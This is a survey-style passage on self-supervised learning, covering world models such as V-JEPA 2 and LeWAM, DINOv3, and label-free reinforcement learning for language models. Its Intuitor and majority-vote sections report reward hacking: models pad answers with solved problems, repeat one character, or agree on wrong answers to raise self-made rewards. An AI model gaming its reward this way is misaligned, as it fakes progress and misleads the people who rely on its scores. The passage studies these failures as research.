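In late 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a more direct remedy for collapse, LeJEPA, which penalises representations for being badly spread out. The penalty, called SIGReg, pushes the representations in a batch towards a Gaussian distribution that has the same spread in every direction. Checking this directly in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the representations onto M random directions and checks each set of projections separately:

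SIGReg(Z) = (1/M) Σ T(Zuₘ)

T(h) = ∫ w(t) |φₕ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt, where φₕ(t) = (1/N) Σ e^(i·t·hₙ)

Z holds the batch's N representations and uₘ is a random direction, so the projection h = Zuₘ contains one number per representation. The function φₕ describes how these numbers are distributed, e^(−t²/2) is the value φₕ would have if they followed a standard bell curve, and w(t) is a weighting. If a collapsed encoder puts every projection at zero, φₕ is 1, while e^(−t²/2) is 0.135 at t = 2, so the squared gap there is 0.75. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions are the same if their projections match in every direction. Checking a finite number of directions only approximates this, and Maes and colleagues use 1,024.

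The full loss is the prediction error plus λ times SIGReg. The weight λ is the only setting that needs careful tuning, while an earlier method had six. In the block-pushing task, success stayed above 80% for any λ between 0.01 and 0.2.

The method assumes that a Gaussian suits the data. In the simplest test, moving a dot between two rooms, the model did worse than the models it was compared with. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple scene has too little variety to fill a high-dimensional Gaussian. However, a linear probe could read the dot's position from the model's representation about as accurately as from that of the best competing model, so the problem may be in the prediction of movement or in the planning.

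### DINOv3 and the decay of local detail

DINOv3 is the largest test so far of several of these ideas together. Siméoni and colleagues trained its 7-billion-parameter encoder for a million steps of 4,096 images each. The loss combines DINO's comparison of whole images, the student's prediction of the teacher's output for hidden patches, and a penalty that spreads apart the representations in a batch.

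As DINOv3 trained, its accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but its segmentation began to get worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. DINOv3 produces one representation for each patch of an image and another that summarises the whole image. As training went on, the patch representations became more like the summary. For example, the representation of a patch of wall behind a cat increasingly resembled that of the whole cat photograph, which does no harm when naming the subject but makes the cat's outline hard to find.

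The remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the model, from before the damage, as a reference:

L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

X_S holds the current model's representation of each patch, scaled to length 1, and X_G holds the earlier model's. Multiplying each matrix by its own transpose gives a table of similarities between every pair of patches, called a Gram matrix. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. If an image has two cat patches and one wall patch, and the similarity between cat and wall has risen from 0.1 to 0.6, each affected entry contributes 0.5² = 0.25. There are two cat-wall pairs, and each appears twice in the table, so the loss is 1. Only the similarities have to match, so the representations can still change.

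Siméoni and colleagues started this correction only after the first million training steps, and segmentation improved within 10,000 more. On ADE20k, a standard segmentation test, the score rose from 50.3 to 53.6. It reached 55.7 when the researchers gave the earlier reference model images at twice the resolution and shrank its output to match. ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%. A reference model from late in training worked less well because its local detail had already decayed.

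The table compares encoders using linear probes for segmentation and depth. The matching test needs no probe.

| Encoder | Training | Segmentation, ADE20k (higher is better) | Indoor depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) | Matching points between views, NAVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 55.9 | 0.309 | 64.4% |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 49.5 | 0.372 | 60.1% |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | Distilled from several encoders, one of them trained on object outlines | 53.0 | 0.340 | 59.4% |
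| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 42.7 | 0.494 | 49.4% |

With larger trained components on top of its frozen encoder, DINOv3 outperformed specialised systems, scoring 63.0 on ADE20k segmentation and 66.1 on COCO, a standard object-detection test. The segmentation score measures how much the predicted regions overlap the true ones, out of 100.

DINOv3's clearest advantage is in identifying the location and shape of objects. It is only about level with caption-trained models at naming what a picture shows. This pattern makes sense because captions rarely describe where an object's edges are. Size alone doesn't explain the result, since Web-DINO, another self-supervised model with 7 billion parameters, scored only 42.7 on ADE20k. The encoders also learned from different images, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the training objective.

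### From watching to acting

Video adds information about movement. Assran and colleagues pretrained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video, then tested the frozen encoder with a small trained classifier. On Something-Something v2, which contains short clips of hand movements, V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3%, compared with 50.7% for DINOv2. On ImageNet, where movement is irrelevant, it scored 85.1%, slightly below DINOv2's 86.1%. V-JEPA 2 also set a record at predicting a cook's action one second ahead. The correct action was among its five guesses 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the previous best model, which had eight times as many parameters.

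To control a robot, a model also has to predict the effects of actions. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of robot-arm video and the arm's recorded movements. The result is a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, in this case after a given action. The training data included failed attempts, and nobody marked which attempts had succeeded.

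The robot plans by searching for actions whose predicted outcome resembles a photograph of the goal. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal photograph into representations. A program then draws several hundred candidate actions at random, and the world model predicts the representation that would follow each one. The program keeps the candidates whose predicted representations are closest to the goal's, draws new ones near them and repeats this several times. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

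The researchers tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each lab. They compared the results with those of Octo, a model trained to imitate over a million demonstrations.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
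| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Planning with representations was also faster than planning with generated video. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action to assess 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. Cosmos, a video-generating model from NVIDIA, took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates and never succeeded at picking up and placing an object.

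However, the pick-and-place results depend on human help. People broke the task into steps for the robot by giving it three goal photographs in order, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

### Short tasks and long ones

Smaller world models can plan faster. LeWorldModel, developed by Maes and colleagues, has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours and plans in under a second. It succeeds 96% of the time on Push-T, the block-pushing task, compared with 92% for a model that uses frozen DINOv2 features. To test whether LeWorldModel had learned any physics, the researchers measured the error in its predictions of what happened next. The error rose sharply when an object teleported, but rose less, and not significantly, when the object changed colour.

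The goals in these tests were only 25 time steps away. Planning further ahead is hard because the model bases each prediction on its previous one, so errors accumulate. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With ten choices per step, there are 10⁵ five-step plans and 10²⁰ twenty-step plans.

*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by also training the model to produce actions like those in its recordings. It starts from these actions and adjusts them to bring the predicted outcome closer to the goal. Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. On one task where two robot arms work together, the figures were 83.3% and 2.8%. When the researchers moved the goal to 100 steps away in four of the tasks, LeWAM's success rate fell to 46.2% and LeWorldModel's to 10.9%.

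Much of this improvement comes from copying recorded actions, some of them by experts. On four tasks, carrying out the proposed actions without planning succeeded 86.7% of the time. Recorded actions also help prevent collapse, because the encoder cannot change them. Without SIGReg, LeWorldModel collapsed completely on Push-T, while LeWAM did not, although its success rate with planning dropped by 25.3 points.

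Fu and colleagues tested LeWAM, without planning, on physical robots, with 30 attempts at each of three tasks. It succeeded in 33.3% of attempts, compared with 38.9% for Diffusion Policy, a standard imitation method, and 28.9% for π0.5, a much larger robot model that builds on a vision-and-language model. These differences amount to a few attempts out of 90, and none of the three systems is reliable.

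A stronger search can even make results worse, because the plan that scores best among thousands of candidates may be one whose outcome the model predicted wrongly. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a separate NVIDIA model also called LeWAM. The model performed better when the search was restricted to actions that a trained policy might produce.

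*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of planning on recordings of real driving. The model uses a frozen DINOv3 encoder and a small network that compresses the encoder's output. For each scene, it predicts the results of 256 possible paths over the next four seconds, then picks the path whose predicted final view is closest to the goal image. Compression cut the planning time from more than 90 seconds to 0.8 seconds. Over 12,146 scenes, with goals about 20 metres away on average, the chosen path ended 4.0 metres from the right place. With 8,192 possible paths, the error fell to 2.8 metres, but planning took 18 seconds.

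The goal image in this test was the real photograph from four seconds later, which a car on the road couldn't have. The test therefore measures how good the predictions are, but is little evidence of whether the system could drive. The system's driving score was 67.3 out of 100 with 256 paths and 72.9 with 8,192. A model that learned to imitate human drivers scored 80.2 without the future photograph. When Zhu and colleagues initialized that model with the world model's compression network, its score rose to 85.4. For now, the world model's representations seem more useful for driving than its planning.

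### Reaching goals without rewards

An agent can also learn to reach goals by trial and error without a world model. Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward, and a reward that arrives only at the end of a long attempt gives a large network little to learn from. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, use a method that finds a target in every attempt, including failures. Wherever the agent ended up, its earlier actions were a way of getting there. The loss is InfoNCE again:

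ℓ = −log [ exp f(s, a, g) / Σⱼ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) ]

Here, s is a situation, a is the action the agent took, and g is a situation it reached later in the same attempt. The sum includes g and situations from other attempts. After training, f is high when an action tends to lead to a goal. The policy, a second network, therefore learns to choose actions that make f high for whatever goal it receives.

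Networks for this kind of control usually have two to five layers. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance two to five times on tasks with a robot arm, over 20 times in long mazes and over 50 times with a simulated human body. The gains often came in jumps. Without any demonstrations, a 4-layer network learned to throw the simulated body towards the target, a 16-layer network learned to walk it there upright, and a 256-layer network learned to vault it over a wall in a maze.

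The method beat the other goal-reaching methods on eight of ten tasks. All ten tasks were simulated, the agent received exact positions and speeds instead of camera images, and the researchers still chose the goals.

### LeCun's case for sensory data

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years as its chief AI scientist. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, which builds world models. He considers large language models useful but expects them to fall short of real intelligence because they work with sequences of symbols and don't learn how the physical world behaves.

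One of LeCun's arguments is about the quantity of visual data. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the two optic nerves, with a million fibres each, carry about 10 bytes per fibre per second. This comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times the text used to train the largest language models of the time. But the result depends heavily on the assumed 10 bytes, and most of what the eye receives repeats what came a moment before. People born blind are no less intelligent, though they receive none of this data.

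A better argument is that video and text contain different kinds of knowledge. As Litman explains LeCun's view, text is already a compressed record of what people know, so predicting it mainly requires a model of how people communicate. To predict a video, a model has to represent that objects continue to exist when hidden and fall when dropped. People rarely write these facts down because readers already know them.

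LeCun has also argued that errors build up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 1,000-token answer would come out right only about once in 23,000 attempts. Later evidence has weakened this argument. Disproving the unit distance conjecture, for example, took a long chain of correct steps. Language models' errors are evidently not independent and fatal, since a model can detect and correct a mistake. World models also accumulate errors, and their sharp fall in success on distant goals suggests that they so far handle these errors less well than language models do.

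Success in mathematics does not refute the rest of LeCun's case, because mathematics consists of symbols. The disagreement is partly about what "general intelligence" has to include. Prediction from text is far ahead at solving problems that someone can write down, but neither approach can yet handle unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar kitchen. The world models tested here are also much smaller than large language models. GPT-3 had about 10,000 times as many parameters as LeWAM.

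The two approaches can also be combined. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder, which had learned without any text, to a language model. The combined system set records among models of about 8 billion parameters on several video question-answering tests, including a score of 84.0% on PerceptionTest.

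## How language models practise problems without answer keys

Reinforcement learning on maths or code normally needs a correct answer or a set of tests for every problem, which people usually supply. Since 2025, researchers have tried replacing these answers and tests with rewards that a computer can work out alone. They can have a program check the result, treat the most common of the model's sampled answers as correct, or use the model's confidence as the reward.

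This method applies reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, using a training signal that comes from the model's own output or from a program. Researchers count it as label-free because no person supplies the answers to the training problems. It stretches the definition of self-supervised learning, in which the target comes from existing data. The training algorithm is the same as with answer keys and reinforces attempts that score above their group's average.

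### Exercises that a program can check

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model write and solve its own exercises, and used Python to check its work. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that reverses a word and removes the vowels turns "label" into "lbl". The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces "lbl", or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. When it has to find an input, "label" and "lbl" are both correct, so Python runs the program on the proposed input instead of comparing it with the original. When it has to write the program, it sees half of the examples and a short description, and its program must reproduce the other half.

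To write a new exercise, the model receives a few earlier ones and an instruction to produce something different. Python runs the proposed program twice and rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output becomes the answer key. The model then attempts the exercise several times and earns a reward both for solving it and for having proposed it:

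r_solve = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0

r_propose = 1 − r̄ if 0 < r̄ < 1, otherwise 0

Here r̄ is the share of attempts that succeed. A proposed exercise solved in two of eight attempts scores 0.75, and one solved in seven scores 0.125. An exercise that the model always or never solves scores zero. The formula favours exercises that the model can only just solve. Training began with a single program, which returned its input unchanged.

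This method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which Alibaba pretrained heavily on code, from 40.2 to 50.4 on code and maths tests. The maths average rose by 15.2 points even though the model had practised only on programs. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems collected by people, scored 48.6. Any post-training would probably have brought some of the improvement, since Alibaba's own post-trained version of the general 7-billion-parameter model scores 46.7. Gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 16.0 to 19.2.

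Other systems use different checkers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes LADDER, which practises integration. A program can test a proposed integral by evaluating it at a few points, even though finding the integral can be hard. AlphaProof trained on millions of maths problems that software had translated into a formal language, in which a proof assistant can check every step. R-Zero also writes its own problems, and aims for ones on which the solver is about 50% confident. It has no outside checker, so it takes the most common answer as correct.

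### Agreement among sampled answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without giving it the answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common one, y, becomes the provisional label. Training then uses 32 of these attempts. An attempt with final answer ŷ earns

R(ŷ) = 1 if ŷ = y, otherwise 0

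With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 and from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME.

Voting works when the right answer is the most common one, even if most attempts are wrong. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a problem give the right answer, 35% agree on one wrong answer and the rest are scattered. He, Zuo and colleagues show that a complete update would change the winning answer's share, p, to

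p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. Real training steps go only part of the way. If e^(1/β) is 2, each full update doubles the winner's odds. The right answer's share grows from 40% to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, while the wrong answer falls from 35% to 9%. With the shares reversed, the same three updates raise the wrong answer to 84% and cut the right one to 9%. The two models differed by only five percentage points at the start.

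The sample can also mislead. With the right answer at 40% and its rival at 35%, the wrong answer would still win about 30% of votes among 64 attempts, but only about 3% of votes among 1,000. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this sampling error from a wrong underlying majority. For a problem with two possible answers, the chance U that the vote is wrong is

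U = B + (1 − 2B)V

B is 0 if the model's most probable answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. V is the chance that the answer with the most votes in a sample of attempts differs from that most probable answer. As the number of attempts grows, V approaches 0, so U approaches 0 if the most probable answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Nobody can tell which from the votes alone. The team's method therefore deals only with sampling error, by making more cautious updates when the votes are divided. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

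Surprisingly, voting helped on AIME even though the provisional label was right for only 37% of problems at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them also differed from the wrong label and correctly earned zero. But when a problem's label is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer, so the improvement must come from problems with correct labels, or from habits that help on many problems.

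Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy by 45.4 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and by 16.8 points on the hardest. On the easiest level, the average response also fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model was probably reaching the limit on many problems, and part of what it learned may have been to finish its answers in time.

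### Confidence as a reward

Voting needs final answers that a program can compare. Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, needs only the model's probabilities. For each problem, the model writes seven responses. The reward for a response o is its self-certainty:

u(o) = −(1 / (|o|·|V|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(|V| · pᵢ(j))

Here |o| is the number of tokens in the response, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at position i. The score measures how far the model's predictions are from an even spread over the vocabulary, regardless of whether the answer is right. With a vocabulary of four tokens, an even spread scores 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08.

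Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with each kind of reward, so their results allow a direct comparison.

| Reward | School maths, GSM8K | Competition maths, MATH-500 | Writing code, LiveCodeBench | Predicting a program's output, CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
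| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training with self-certainty worked nearly as well as training with true answers on maths, and better on code, which the training problems did not include. Zhao, Kang and colleagues suggest that self-certainty helps because it scores the whole response, and the model learned to reason in words before writing a program. Self-certainty also raised the maths score of OLMo-2, a model whose training data is public, from 30.2% to 37.2%. Training with true answers raised it to 37.4%.

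The largest gain, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rise from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, is the least informative, because the model had been producing repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts and mainly needed to learn the format. Llama3.2-3B-Base also started near zero and stayed there, because confidence can only be used to select among outputs a model already produces, and this model produced useful ones too rarely.

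A confidence reward is also easy to exploit. When the researchers scored responses with a frozen copy of the starting model, the model being trained learned within about 100 updates to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Responses grew longer and accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model instead prevented this in their runs. Rewarding low entropy, a similar measure of confidence, drove the 1.5-billion-parameter model to print the same character whatever the prompt.

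### How far self-made rewards scale

These rewards eventually fail in longer training runs. He, Zuo and colleagues used majority voting to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, the model did as well as or better than one trained with true answers on three competition tests. Then its accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. The team tried five rewards based on the model's own outputs and varied four training settings, but performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps.

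The voting reward can rise like this because it measures only agreement. A model that answered "0" to every problem would get the full reward each time. The update formula also keeps pushing the most common answer's share towards 100%. Answers become less varied as a result, and this happened faster when training used voting than when it used true answers. Once all attempts at a problem agree, their rewards are equal and learning stops. If the agreed answer is wrong, introducing a real answer key at that point may not correct it.

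Each reward fails in a different way. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens made the model's answers too short, because every extra token lowers the product. Entropy rewards led to repetition. Voting and self-certainty rewards kept working the longest.

He, Zuo and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, the most likely answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This supports the view that such training mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining.

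Voting remained stable for 600 steps with training sets of 32 or 128 problems, but sets of 512 or more led to collapse. The researchers think that a small set lets the model memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. In one test, they chose 32 problems on which almost every initial vote was wrong. Training pushed the model towards those wrong answers but improved its accuracy on two other competition tests, so it must have taught the model something other than the answers. Voting is therefore useful for adapting a model to a small set of questions, but unlike pretraining, it does not keep improving with more data.

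Pretraining also determines which models benefit. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models improved with self-made rewards on maths and science, while Llama models did not. Qwen models also failed to improve on graph puzzles. The Llama models reached high training rewards sooner, but their written reasoning often failed to support their answers. Their answers were more varied than Qwen's, so lack of variety did not explain the failure. After further pretraining on maths and fine-tuning on worked reasoning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model could learn from self-made rewards too. The method therefore worked best after someone had supplied good examples of reasoning.

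These experiments used models of at most about 8 billion parameters. A larger model should start with more accurate votes, which would delay the decline, but its answers could agree and still be wrong.

### When random rewards work too

Improvement after training does not show that the reward contained any information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards, some deliberately useless. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 before training was 49.4%.

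| Reward | Which responses earned it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Those matching a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

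Training with random rewards raised accuracy almost three quarters as much as training with rewards based on true answers. On Llama and OLMo models, however, uninformative rewards like these mostly had no effect or lowered accuracy.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen result to a behaviour learned in pretraining. In 65% of its responses, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in its reasoning, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without code 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any further training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

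Random rewards should strengthen each of a model's habits as often as they weaken it. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, a detail of the algorithm, upsets this balance. Clipping limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability, typically to 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 10% can then rise only to 12%, but the limit for a token at 90% is 108%, which it can never reach. Common habits therefore have more room to grow. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, which rose in some runs and fell in others by chance.

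Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews evidence that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test the model had not seen, only correct rewards brought stable gains. But the review also cites work that found the effect of clipping too small to matter and reported gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and it leaves the question open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the training prompts also matter. Random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math when it trained on maths questions, but with ordinary chat prompts it barely improved on one maths test and got worse on another.

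A gain on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math is weak evidence for any new reward, and the best-known TTRL results use this model. When Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models, it consistently helped the Qwen models but often did nothing for the others. However, Zuo and colleagues reported gains on Llama and Mistral models, so the effect is not confined to Qwen. The evidence for Intuitor is better in this respect, because random rewards badly damaged the Qwen2.5-3B model that self-certainty improved. The confidence score must therefore have carried some information. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that training should at least beat giving the untrained model a better prompt.

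### Which tasks give a dependable signal

A self-made reward is most dependable when something outside the model decides it, and when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Running a program, testing an integral and checking a formal proof all meet these conditions, and none of them becomes less accurate as the model changes. But these checks cover only part of what people want. A program can pass its tests and fail on an input that nobody tried, and a proof assistant cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. A model may also learn to get high scores from its grader without doing the task.

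A model can sometimes check its own solutions. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution takes only arithmetic. He, Zuo and colleagues had small Qwen3 models judge their own solutions to these puzzles. The judgements became less accurate after about 200 training steps, as the models began to exploit them, but accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved kept rising. A base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and the share of puzzles it solved rose from about 60% to over 80%.

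Voting is reliable for problems with short answers that the model already tends to get right, but this excludes many of the problems where help would be most valuable. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the most frequent answer is often wrong on complex reasoning tasks. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a tool to check the candidate answers, which can keep a common wrong answer from winning the vote and being reinforced in training.

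Medical advice, historical judgement and essay writing have no tool that can check answers automatically. A model can generate several answers and treat the most common one as correct, but two good essays will not match word for word, and where answers do match, the most common one may be a misconception. A program can also compute a confidence score for any text, but the score is useful only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right, and checking that requires answers from people.

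## Where human supervision remains when labels are removed

Language models trained without answer keys still did best after someone gave them good examples of reasoning. Pretraining also depends on people, though less obviously. Lao, a computer scientist at Louisiana State University, argued at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 that unlabelled data can still contain a lot of human supervision, because people decide what to photograph, which pictures to keep and which differences a model should ignore.

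An encoder has built-in assumptions that held for its training images but may not hold for new ones. This mattered less when researchers applied a model to the kind of data it had learned from, such as handwritten digits. Now the same encoder may have to handle holiday photographs, X-rays and satellite images.

### What people photograph and write

Lao searched Google Images for "tiger" and "cup". The tigers were mostly centred and in standard poses, and the cups often had their handles on the right. These photographic habits help methods that train an encoder to represent two crops of one photograph alike. Two crops of a centred tiger usually both show part of the tiger, but in a photograph of a street market, one crop may show a fish stall and the other a bicycle. Training the encoder to represent those two crops alike teaches it to ignore a real difference.

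ImageNet also reflects human choices after its labels are removed. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and collected roughly equal numbers of pictures for each. Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021) therefore say in *Divide and Contrast* that self-supervised learning on ImageNet is not completely "self-supervised". When they pretrained BYOL on 95 million Flickr photographs instead, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.3% to 65.3%.

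Lao reports a similar pattern for the DINO family. ImageNet accuracy rises when the models are trained on more pictures centred on one object, but drops when the extra pictures are more generic. Lao concludes that the objective keeps enforcing assumptions that no longer fit the data. That is plausible, but ImageNet also consists of pictures of centred objects, so it favours models trained on such pictures. In *DINOv2* (2023), the report on DINOv3's predecessor, a model trained on unselected web images scored 83.3% on ImageNet, against 85.8% for one trained on selected images. On ADE20k, which tests segmentation of whole scenes, the model trained on unselected images did slightly better, with 48.5 against 47.7.

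Text contains even more human judgement. A web page of quiz questions followed by answers is close to a labelled dataset, and a product review that ends with a star rating is close to a labelled example. A next-token model learns from both, although nobody wrote them to train it.

### What developers keep

Most developers don't train on everything they collect. For *DINOv2*, a program searched 1.2 billion web images for the ones most similar to pictures in ImageNet, Google Landmarks and other curated collections, which produced a training set of 142 million images. The paper describes this filtering as unsupervised, and it used no labels or captions, but the people who built those collections had already decided what the program would look for.

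For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which had already passed the platform's moderation. They used DINOv2's representations to group the images into clusters at five levels, from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 large ones, and sampled evenly across them so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. This left 1.689 billion images. They then added images similar to those in datasets they had chosen, and the whole of some public datasets, including ImageNet-1k, the standard version of ImageNet.

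One training step in ten used only ImageNet-1k, and each of its photographs would have appeared about 320 times over the whole run. In shorter test runs, models trained on the full mixture scored higher than models trained on the raw Instagram images, by 2.4 points on ImageNet and 16.9 points on iNaturalist, a test of recognising species.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, object to this "benchmark-centric data curation", which they think could leave models fragile on unfamiliar data. They trained Pixio, an improved version of the hidden-patch method, on 2 billion web images, which they filtered more lightly. Their filter favours images that an earlier model reconstructed poorly, which removes many plain product photographs, and drops images with little colour variety, which removes many pages of text.

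Removing images of text from the training data is also a human choice, and whether it helps depends on what the model is for. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) did the opposite. They kept only the 1.3% of their images that showed charts, tables or documents, without changing the training objective or the number of steps. The score on ChartQA, a test of questions about charts, rose from 23.3 to 47.5, while the score for general questions about pictures fell by 2.1 points.

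Fan and colleagues also provide the best example of DINO-style training working without pictures like ImageNet's. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2 billion web images, reached 86.5% on ImageNet, against 86.0% for DINOv2. Siméoni and colleagues describe this work as scaling "without data curation", but the images came from MetaCLIP, whose makers matched captions against a long list of terms from WordNet and Wikipedia and limited how many images each common term could contribute. The training images were therefore selected using captions, even though the encoder never received the captions as input.

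Developers of language models select text in similar ways. For GPT-2, OpenAI used web pages linked in Reddit posts that had a score of at least three from other users' votes. For GPT-3, it trained a classifier to find pages resembling that collection, Wikipedia and books, so Reddit users' taste influenced a much larger body of text. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and tested it on American school newspapers. The filter tended to rate papers from larger schools in richer, more urban areas as higher quality.

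Filtering remains common because it improves the trained models. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) cites two large text collections, FineWeb and DataComp-LM, among the evidence that good selection produces better models from less data.

### Which alterations count as harmless

Methods that compare altered copies of an image need someone to decide which alterations leave its meaning unchanged. Lao gives the example of horizontal flipping, which still leaves a horse recognizable as a horse but turns a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign.

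Flipping may do less damage in practice than this suggests. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) tested DINOv2-style encoders on German road signs. Accuracy was 80.3% with the usual alterations, including flipping, and 76.3% with only cropping and resizing. The second model also went without colour changes and blurring, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of flipping. Also, only eight of the test's 43 kinds of sign have a mirror-image partner.

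Rotation is a clearer example. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to predict which of four orientations an image was in. The probe was right 61.1% of the time with an ordinary MoCo encoder. Accuracy fell to 43.3% when they added rotation to the alterations used in training, so that the encoder learned to ignore it.

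The choice of alteration also affects which kind of robustness a model gains. Xiao and colleagues designed a method that trains one part of a model's representation to ignore each alteration and another part to record it. A model trained with rotation scored 34.2% on photographs of objects from unusual angles and 42.7% on corrupted images, while one trained with altered textures scored 30.1% and 51.3%.

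These choices seem to matter less as training data grows. Moutakanni and colleagues reached 84.0% on ImageNet when they altered images only by cropping them and hiding patches. They also tried applying the same colour change to every crop of an image, which adds variety without teaching the model to ignore colour. Accuracy stayed well above 80% when the training set was large. They conclude that alterations help mainly by making the data more varied.

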